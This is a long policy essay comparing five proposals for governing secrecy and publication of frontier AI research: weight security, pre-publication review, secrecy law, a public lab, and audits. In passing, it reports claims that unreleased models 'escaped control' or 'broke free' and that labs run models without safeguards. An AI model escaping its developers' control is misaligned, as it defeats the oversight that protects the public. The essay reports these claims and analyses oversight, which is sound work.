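One argument for protecting universities is that research can take decades to have its greatest effect. Aiken and colleagues trace America's current position in AI to research from the 1980s and 1990s, and expect today's research to matter most in 20 to 30 years. Another argument is the cost of controlling access to unclassified work. The Federation of American Scientists article on research security cites an estimate by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, that a research programme spending $1 million to $3 million a year might have to spend about the same again on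 security.

A resolution of this kind would express an opinion without binding any agency, so Congress could keep adding restrictions in the annual defence acts. It would also do nothing about most American research, which companies carry out. The White House anticipated this in 1985, when it warned in NSDD-189 that "a more significant problem may well develop" as partnerships between government, universities and industry grew. People involved in drafting the directive told the former White House official who wrote the Federation of American Scientists article that they had worried about losing control over industry-funded research.

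The former official proposes putting companies under contract and helping pay for their clearances and security. The labs' private capital makes this look less promising than it is, because the government would only have to cover enough of the cost of the measures it wants, not match a lab's investment. The article's example is less convincing. The Defense Department used a contract to ensure that SpaceX would not cut off its Starlink internet service in Ukraine, but securing a service is easier than controlling what a company's engineers know. The former official also acknowledges that some companies would refuse the money.

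The two sources also disagree about universities. The former official wants agencies to apply the definition of basic research more strictly, and wants the heads of the NSF and similar agencies to have the power to classify. These changes would give NSDD-189 the working classification procedure it lacks at those agencies, but they could shrink the area of open research that Aiken and colleagues want to protect.

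### A secrecy statute for dangerous research

Mark and Scher examine a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. Congress would authorise certain agencies to classify kinds of AI research even if it received no public funding, and researchers could publish their findings once the government declassified them. Mark and Scher call this a sound policy but don't specifically endorse making it a priority.

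The proposed law would extend classification, which now covers only information the government owns or controls, to private work. A lab would give up its freedom to publish the research the law covered, and in return it would know that its American competitors were under the same rule. At present, a lab that withholds a dangerous method has no assurance that a rival won't describe it at a conference a month later. If Congress also copied the 1954 version of the Atomic Energy Act, companies with cleared staff could see one another's restricted findings. The classifying agency and federal prosecutors would enforce the law, and research outside its definition would stay open.

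Mark and Scher give an example of how much one withheld result can matter. Around 1940, physicists in the United States withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work very well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Their programme might have gone quite differently if they had read the American figure. But the physicists withheld it voluntarily, before Congress had passed any such law, and the secrecy worked because the Germans made a mistake that a competent rival would have avoided.

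Secrecy can also harm the people who work under it. The Federation of American Scientists article retells physicist Richard Feynman's story about Manhattan Project staff who were separating uranium at Oak Ridge. They did not know enough nuclear physics to solve their production problems, and they risked a serious accident until Feynman and others persuaded the government to let them be told. A lab that had to restrict what its staff knew in the same way might keep a new training method from the safety researchers who most needed to understand it.

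Besides raising the problem of prior restraint, a secrecy law would be hard to enforce. A public trial can confirm the leaked secret or expose others, so agencies often deal with leakers through internal discipline. Such discipline works on people who have a government job or a clearance to lose, but many lab engineers have neither. Clearances don't always prevent leaks either. In 2023 the authorities arrested Jack Teixeira, a guardsman, over Top Secret documents about the war in Ukraine that had circulated in online chat rooms.

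A defender of the law can answer that it need not catch everyone, because most companies and investors obey criminal law. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, informally estimates that an international ban would cut frontier AI research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but stresses that the figure is speculative. The estimate is also for a ban on the research itself, whereas under a secrecy law the labs would continue their research, with more to keep secret every year. Scher also notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to secure.

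The agency in charge would also need freedom from ordinary procedure. Mark and Scher find that under the Paperwork Reduction Act, getting approval to send companies a new set of questions can take more than 200 days. They want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from that act and from the usual steps for making rules. The exemptions would let officials keep up with the technology, but would also remove most of outsiders' chances to object to what officials were classifying.

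### Review before publication

Officials could instead review research before publication and block only the parts that worry them. Such review is one of 28 methods Scher lists for checking whether researchers are obeying restrictions on AI research. Scher wrote the list for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, and leaves open which research governments should restrict. But many of the methods apply to known organisations that have agreed to inspection, which is roughly the position a frontier lab would be in under a US law.

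Put together, those methods would follow a project from beginning to end:

- The lab registers its research plans, and reviewers flag any that seem likely to break the rules.
- While the work goes on, an AI system scans the lab's code and experiment logs and reports only possible violations, so that inspectors don't see other trade secrets.
- The lab keeps records that inspectors can ask for, and employees from different divisions sign statements that no restricted research is under way.
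- The lab submits its results before it publishes them.

The early steps matter most because a review of manuscripts alone would miss the labs' most valuable methods. Registration is also the step most like the decision that NSDD-189 requires before a grant, since the lab would learn of an objection before spending the money.

In this exchange, a lab shows its plans, code and drafts to outside reviewers and gets an early answer. Whatever they clear stays open. A US version would need an agency with technical staff to run it. Congress would also have to add a deadline for the reviewers, a route of appeal, and some assurance that officials wouldn't later object to work they had cleared. Without these, a lab would disclose a great deal and get very little in return. The voluntary cryptography scheme of 1981 at least had a committee for disputes.

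A determined researcher could avoid the review by working on a small scale. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100 AI chips provide. Few consumers own that much computing power, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

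Scher replies that ideas which work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so developers eventually have to test them on big clusters, where inspectors can watch and check the training code for new methods. This argument is stronger for a domestic law than for a treaty, because the hardest problem for a treaty is a secret data centre run by a government, whereas the American frontier labs are well known and generally obey the law. Whistleblowers would help catch violations that inspectors miss. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

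Making the judgments would be harder than collecting the information. Scher concedes that nobody can easily predict where research will lead, so reviewers might approve a dull-looking change that later proved dangerous, or block a safety project because it resembled work on capabilities. They would also hold the research plans of every leading lab, which would make their office a prime target for spies. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for repression, surveillance, or the suppression of legitimate research.

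### Guard the weights and publish the safety work

A fourth approach would divide a lab's output by type. The lab would protect its model weights and most important training methods to a fixed standard, and publish its safety findings and test results. Officials would not have to read each paper, because the lab can already tell these kinds of material apart.

The best-known standard for weights comes from RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* describes five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a lab should be able to stop:

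| Level | Attackers the lab should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The lower levels call for ordinary security, such as strong logins and prompt software updates. At the higher levels, a lab keeps its weights on a few closely guarded systems, limits how many employees can reach them, and restricts how fast data can leave the machines, so that nobody can copy a huge file unnoticed. RAND thought in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable, and that a lab would probably need help from security agencies to reach it. A standard meant to protect against foreign intelligence services would have to start at level 4.

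Adoption of safety policies is incomplete and mostly voluntary. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that sixteen companies agreed in May 2024 to publish such policies and that four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one. The policies name model abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, that would trigger stronger protection.

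Google DeepMind has used RAND's levels to set some of its targets. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop most attackers other than states, and did not claim it could keep out the most sophisticated attackers. Scher judged in 2026 that corporate security was unlikely to withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. On that evidence, we can't assume the labs have reached level 4, whatever targets their policies set.

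Under this arrangement, a lab gives up money and some convenience, since researchers work more slowly when they can't easily reach the model. In return, it gets protection for its most valuable property and keeps the right to publish safety work without asking permission. Each lab now enforces its own policy, but an agency could enforce a common standard through contracts, or Congress could set one by law. The arrangement replaces the clear line that classification gave universities, and unlike classification it doesn't depend on who owns the information.

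Training methods fit this arrangement less well than weights, because engineers still know the methods when they change jobs. Scher expects secrecy about methods to delay a rival's progress, not prevent it. That is a fair objection to promising too much, but a delay still has value. Besides its central idea, a training recipe includes large collections of data and practice tasks for the model, which a lab can guard much as it guards weights.

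The standard also can't apply to a model whose weights the developer gives away. A law would have to either exempt open-weight models, which would leave a large gap, or forbid their release above some level of ability, which would make it a licensing law rather than a security rule.

Published safety findings would be worth less if nobody outside the lab could test them. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations complained that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They also wrote that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents in which unreleased models escaped control. They asked for security and safety standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits. An auditor can examine a guarded model on the lab's premises, so strong security and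 outside checking are compatible, provided the lab can't choose what the auditor reports.

### What the pending bills would make labs disclose

Some of this disclosure is already compulsory or may become so. According to ARI's plan for federal law (2026), three states had passed laws by August 2026 on safety frameworks, the documents in which a developer explains how it manages severe risks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had also each published a plan for federal law. Three federal proposals were pending in early December.

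The July 2026 version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which she has since revised, has the most detailed terms. The largest developers would publish their safety frameworks and submit to independent audits, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new frontier model, according to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI).

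Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the deadline would be 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier draft, and three of the four kinds of reportable incident need not involve harm. Larger developers would enter a public register and disclose their owners. The same official would write minimum requirements for the safety frameworks, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

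Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would rely less on publication and require developers to submit advanced models for approval before releasing them. Independent organisations would check the models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) observe that the bill would in effect put the Trump administration's existing review into law.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Officials could also require a lab to state limits on how fast its models' abilities would grow and to keep to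 them. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three bills, but note that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Testing models before labs use them internally would close an important gap. The labs' unreleased models produced the mathematical results and encryption findings of 2026, so a review that begins shortly before release comes too late for discoveries of that kind.

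According to their sponsors and press reports, the bills would require labs to disclose how they manage risk but not how they train their models. This fits the fourth proposal's division between safety work and trade secrets. But much of the information would go to officials or auditors rather than the public, so other scientists could use only part of it. A lab might also challenge a duty to publish as compelled speech.

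The administration has acted without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's task force on advanced AI, the SI Force, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### A public laboratory under the old conditions

The last proposal would move some of the research to a place where the bargain still works. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that the Commerce Department set up a federally funded research and development centre. The government pays for such a centre over the long term, but an outside organisation runs it. The California Institute of Technology, for example, manages the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA.

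The proposed centre would study how to measure what AI models can do, look for security flaws in American and foreign models, and advise on export controls. Its fundamental research would fall under NSDD-189. The Commerce Department would enforce the terms through its contract with the operator. The arrangement would restore both federal funding and publication, but only for work done at the centre.

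Companies would not have to give up anything, although the centre would work much better if they let it study their closed models. They would get trusted tests and standards, which FAS expects to help them sell abroad. Researchers would get the freedom to publish. FAS notes that many leading industry researchers have looked for university posts despite much lower salaries, which suggests that they value this freedom. FAS also reports that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap that applies to most government employees, and senior researchers at least five times the cap, but a contractor can pay more than a government office.

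The weakness of the FAS proposal is the centre's small size. FAS describes a small version with dozens of researchers, costing a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence research centre with about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. That budget is less than a two-thousandth of private investment in American AI in 2025. FAS estimates that building an industry-scale model from scratch costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a single model could use up the centre's whole annual budget.

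FAS replies that the centre doesn't need to build such models to evaluate them. Its staff could experiment on models that others had trained, and build small ones of their own with a few million dollars' worth of computing a year. This is a good answer for the science of testing, but it doesn't bring frontier training methods back into open research, because the companies would still develop them in private. The centre would also start slowly. Recent centres took about 18 months to establish after they were first announced, and in 2026 Chinese developers needed less time than that to match the best American models of the day.

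### The five proposals compared

The proposals can be combined. Congress could reaffirm NSDD-189, set a security standard for model weights, and fund a public laboratory without raising the constitutional problems of a secrecy law. But the proposals with the least legal risk tend to depend most on the labs' cooperation.

| Proposal | Funding lever | Publication | Clarity of the line | Legal exposure | Dependence on labs' consent |
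|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep NSDD-189 for universities | Strong for universities; for labs, only through contracts | Universities publish; labs choose | Clear for universities; sets no line for labs | Low | High |
| Secrecy statute | None | Covered research stays secret until declassified | Better for a narrow subject than for training methods in general | High, as a prior restraint | Low in law, but officials must learn that the research exists |
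| Review before publication | None | Open once reviewers clear it | Depends on a definition that Scher leaves open | High if reviewers can forbid publication | Low if compulsory |
| Guard weights, publish safety work | Optional, through contracts or subsidies | Safety findings open; weights and key methods secret | Clear for weights, less so for methods | Low for security rules; some for compelled disclosure | High now; low if Congress sets the standard |
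| Public laboratory | Strong inside the laboratory | Open unless classified | Clear | Low | High for access to closed models |

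## Arguments that no comparable settlement is possible

Most of these proposals depend on the labs' cooperation, and there are four serious reasons to doubt that it could produce a lasting agreement. The labs may not want what universities wanted. The government may have too little leverage over them. The technology may change faster than anyone can write rules for it. Outsiders may have no way to check whether anyone keeps the terms. Commentators have made parts of each argument, but none appears to have published any of the four in full, so the versions below combine points from several sources.

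### Nobody at the table asks for publication

A rule that protects publication needs a party that wants to publish and can withhold something the government needs. Universities were that party in the 1980s. Frontier labs have plenty to withhold, but they would keep their most valuable methods secret anyway, and the outsiders who want to read about those methods have no such leverage. If this is right, the labs and the government will agree on secrecy without anyone bargaining for openness.

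The labs' public requests are consistent with this argument. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded on the same day for strict limits. It concluded that the companies don't trust themselves, or one another, in an unregulated race. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that they may simply want rules that keep out new competitors. In either case, the companies were asking for limits on AI development, not asking to publish more about it.

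The best reply is that other people can speak for openness. Among them, allied governments have the strongest record of changing American policy. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration used export controls to try to make British, French and West German companies break their contracts for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European governments resisted and Washington eventually backed down, as the historians John Krige and Mario Daniels recount in *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. In June 2026, days after Commerce Secretary Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models, Axios reported that he was leading meetings alongside the G7 summit about wider access to advanced AI. He lifted the controls about two weeks later, though Anthropic's concessions explain this at least as well as allied pressure does.

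Allies mostly want to use the models. A British agency with access to Mythos 5 still can't see how Anthropic trained it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, complains that the question of who may use these models has moved quietly from open politics into national security.

Customers, by contrast, want better models sooner. A lawsuit in September accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). As the suit illustrates, rival labs that agree among themselves to hold back research risk antitrust claims, so the government would probably have to authorise any such agreement.

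Scientists and campaigners have had a small effect. OpenAI gave mathematicians only part of the information they asked for. Protect Democracy requested the White House's rules on reviewing models and received 132 pages in September, but Marcus found that they disclosed very little (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

Lab staff have more bargaining power because the labs compete to hire them. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) notes that employees have become increasingly vocal about regulating frontier AI. But speaking up about regulation is different from demanding to publish, and Google DeepMind imposed a six-month embargo on some papers even though many scientists value publishing.

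Developers that release their models' weights do have a commercial interest in openness. But according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House largely left open-source developers out when it showed its framework to the big labs. So no one speaks for publication partly because of whom officials chose to consult.

The argument also assumes that publication is the only thing worth bargaining for. In 1982 the National Academy of Sciences panel found that technology companies generally accepted limits on classified work and on technologies controlled under defence contracts. But many of their leaders wanted officials to say more clearly which technologies were restricted and what damage would follow without controls, and to lift controls promptly once the United States lost its monopoly on the information. They also valued being free to hire anyone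 well trained.

Frontier labs want similar things. Rozenshtein notes that Dario Amodei, who favours giving the government power to block dangerous models, also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The government could offer the labs predictable rules in return for better security. Such a deal looks possible, but it would protect publication only if someone other than the labs and the security agencies insisted that it do so.

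### What the government can threaten and promise

The argument from leverage is that a government can hold a company to an agreement only if it can withhold something the company needs. The labs don't need federal money, while the armed forces and intelligence agencies increasingly need the labs' models. Punishing a lab would therefore hurt the government too, and the labs could drop any terms they came to dislike. Just Security also argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed compulsory licensing without authority from Congress, and that the courts would have stopped an attempt.

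Lutnick's June 2026 letter to Anthropic largely refuted the claim that the government has no leverage over the labs. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6, although, according to Stratfor, it said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns instead that a government which vets models before release has immense leverage, and could move from seeking useful concessions to making demands that restrict free speech.

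Contracts give officials some influence as well. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts. Congress could also change who pays when a model causes harm, for example by protecting labs from some lawsuits if they meet an agreed security standard.

However, a drastic measure that works well as a threat for two weeks may do too much damage to keep up for a year. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted to end the June dispute quickly because a long ban on a frontier model could reduce confidence in the whole American AI industry.

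A bigger obstacle is that the labs may not trust the government to keep its side of a bargain. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the June shutdown as arbitrary licensing imposed after the fact. A lab has little reason to make concessions if officials can restrict its products anyway. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* therefore calls for Congress to pass a law binding both this administration and the next.

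A president's promise is weaker than a statute, but it can last. Any president since Reagan could have cancelled NSDD-189. Instead, according to the National Academies, Condoleezza Rice reaffirmed it as national security adviser shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Ashton Carter did so later as an under secretary of defense. The old settlement survived because successive officials found it useful. A new one would need the same support, plus firmer limits on export letters than universities needed.

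### Whether rules can keep up

The Cold War settlement took three and a half years to reach. OpenAI's releases from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 came an average of 44 days apart. At that rate, one company would release about 29 models in three and a half years, although many would be modest updates.

The argument from speed is that officials would need years to agree on a description of what a settlement covers, and by then the description would no longer fit the technology. *Export Control as National Security Policy*, a response to Krige and Daniels in *Issues in Science and Technology*, makes a narrower version of this argument about export controls. It estimates that coordinating them internationally takes two years or more, and doubts that officials can know that far ahead what they should worry about.

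Officials can act faster when they deal with only a few companies. Agencies designed the 2026 review of frontier models in two months. Interim rules are also possible. Daniels and Krige write in *Roundtable XXIV-8* (Epstein, Link and colleagues, 2022), a discussion of their work by other historians, that Congress kept renewing its export control powers for 70 years before making them permanent in 2018. That history also gives labs reason to be cautious about accepting a rule because it is called temporary.

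The speed argument is most convincing against lists. The Bucy task force expected its focus on know-how to simplify export controls. Daniels and Krige write that it had the opposite effect, and by the early 1980s the Pentagon had an 800-page list of militarily critical technologies. A similar list for AI would be out of date before officials finished it.

NSDD-189 names no technologies, which helps explain why it has lasted through the changes in computing since 1985. A settlement for frontier labs could also avoid naming them. It could fix how long officials have to answer, who hears an appeal and when a restriction expires, and leave the technical thresholds to a body that can revise them every few months. This solution would also fail if AI progressed so fast that even an answer within 30 days came too late.

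### Agreements that outsiders cannot check

People who rely on an agreement need to be able to tell when somebody breaks it. In 1985 scientists often could, because a university could read the conditions in its own grant and people at a conference noticed when papers disappeared from the programme. An agreement to withhold research leaves no such signs, because the results were never public. Only the lab and the agencies it has told know what it withheld, and both may prefer to say nothing. The public then can't rely on the agreement, because it can't tell whether the agreement is working.

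This argument had plenty of support in 2026. VandeHei could not establish whether every lab had paused its encryption work when the government asked. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported a warning from Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written papers with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, that labs often run models internally without safeguards. A customer who uses only the released version would not notice.

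The government's own checks also raise doubts. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), officials recently asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Mingyan Liu makes the fullest published criticism in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objecting that the NSA's director can both set the secret standard for frontier models and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

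Auditors could see things that are hidden from the public. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a plan that includes independent testing, though they disagree about the federal government's role. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the accord provides for both internal and external audits, and that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

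Much depends on who employs the auditors. Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the government's standards for frontier models. These centres already have secure buildings and qualified staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. But they depend on the government, so they would be better placed to resist pressure from a lab than from the Pentagon.

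Inspection inside a closed institution is an old idea. According to Daniels and Krige, the United States insisted in the 1970s on having its own monitors present when Soviet scientists at Serpukhov used American high-performance computers. The American and Soviet governments trusted each other much less than the U.S. government and the AI labs do now.

Delayed disclosure would let outsiders check the auditors too. A lab could write a sealed record of each withheld finding and immediately publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. Once the danger had passed, the lab would release the record, and anyone could confirm that it existed on the earlier date. This would work well for a weakness in encryption, which does much less harm after organisations have replaced the affected systems, but less well for a training method, which a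 company may have commercial reasons to keep secret indefinitely. It also can't reveal a finding that the lab never recorded.

More simply, officials could immediately adapt the Corson panel's idea of a regular count of restrictions. They could publish how many models they have delayed and how many findings they have asked labs to withhold, without describing the models or findings.

Under the old settlement, scientists without clearances couldn't judge whether an agency had classified the right projects either. They could accept this because most university research stayed open. An agreement with frontier labs would cover much more hidden work, so it would need much stronger auditing. The argument therefore succeeds against a private understanding between labs and agencies, but not against an agreement that gives independent auditors full access and freedom to report.

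### The view that nothing has broken

A sceptic could say that there is nothing to settle, because the bargain never covered companies and the US government has long restricted what they may tell foreigners. Most of the evidence for this comes from Daniels and Krige's history of export controls, *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America* (2022). Daniels and Krige don't make this argument about AI labs, and they say that as historians they are uncomfortable offering policy lessons.

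They trace controls on unclassified know-how to between 1917 and 1945. A 1940 law gave the government oversight of the arms, machine tools and technical knowledge, such as blueprints, that companies sent abroad. The controls later expanded to research universities. On this account, fundamental research was exempted from a system that officials had built for business. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy who reviewed the book for Epstein and colleagues, calls that system the country's largest "state apparatus of formal censorship" because it also applies to people who have no clearance and no government funding.

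These controls can cover technical advice as well as hardware, as the case of the satellite maker Loral shows. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying one of its commercial satellites crashed, and Loral's engineers investigated the failure with the Chinese. American authorities charged that their advice could help China improve its ballistic missiles. Loral agreed to a $20 million fine to settle the case and came close to bankruptcy. Thirty years after the crash, Anthropic faced the same kind of law, applied to a different product.

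Historians also dispute whether controls on knowledge have grown over the long run, as Daniels and Krige hold. Mark Wilson, another of the reviewers, thinks the two haven't shown this and that earlier histories describe cycles of tightening and loosening. The figures in the discussion give Wilson some support. If the three estimates measure the same thing, the share of American exports that needed a specific licence fell from about 12% in 1966 to less than 5% in 1979, then rose to 40% in the mid-1980s. Daniels and Krige answer that the control list kept growing, with its index going from about eight pages in the late 1950s to 78 in 2022. They also concede that nobody can say with certainty how well the controls worked.

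None of this affects the sceptic's main point. Export law covered corporate know-how throughout the Cold War, and the government has not broken a promise to the labs, because it never made them one.

The exemption for published research has different effects when most of the leading work in a science happens inside companies. The Bucy task force defined technology as the application of science to making products, and insisted that "Technology is not science". That distinction let officials control what companies knew about manufacturing while leaving university science alone. A frontier lab's training method fits both categories, because it is the know-how behind a product and may also be the most advanced result in its field. The exemption that once kept most of the frontier of basic science open now leaves much of the AI frontier closed, although the law has not changed.

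Secrecy at the labs also affects people outside them. The National Academy of Sciences panel observed that high-technology companies relied on universities for young people trained at the frontier of their fields, but professors can't teach methods they have never seen. Officials lose independent advice, since the people who best understand a secret method work for the company that owns it. Universities may not remain a secure home for open science either. Krige (2015) describes how commercial ambitions and national security rules have reshaped research on campus.

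The transistor also supports the sceptic's case, although the Corson panel used it to show the benefits of openness. It came from Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, which shows that science inside a company need not be secret. But AT&T was a regulated monopoly facing an antitrust suit when it shared the technology. It had much less to fear from competitors than an AI lab whose closest rivals are a few months behind.

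### Which obstacles could be fatal

The arguments about leverage and speed affect what form a settlement should take more than whether one is possible. They are reasons to prefer a statute to an informal promise, and fixed deadlines to a list of technologies. It is more serious that no party wants publication and that secret research is hard to check, because each problem makes the other worse. Outsiders need audits and eventual disclosure to check secret research, but the labs and security agencies that would have to agree to these measures gain little from them.

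If only the labs and the agencies negotiate, they will probably settle on secrecy with weak outside checks. The unpublished review framework and the voluntary accord of September already look much like this. Such an arrangement might protect the labs' secrets and last for years, but it would not be comparable to the bargain of 1985, which gave scientists a public rule they could cite against an agency. A comparable settlement would need someone to represent the people excluded from the negotiations. Congress is the most plausible candidate, because it can require independent audits and set disclosure dates whether or not the labs and the agencies want them.
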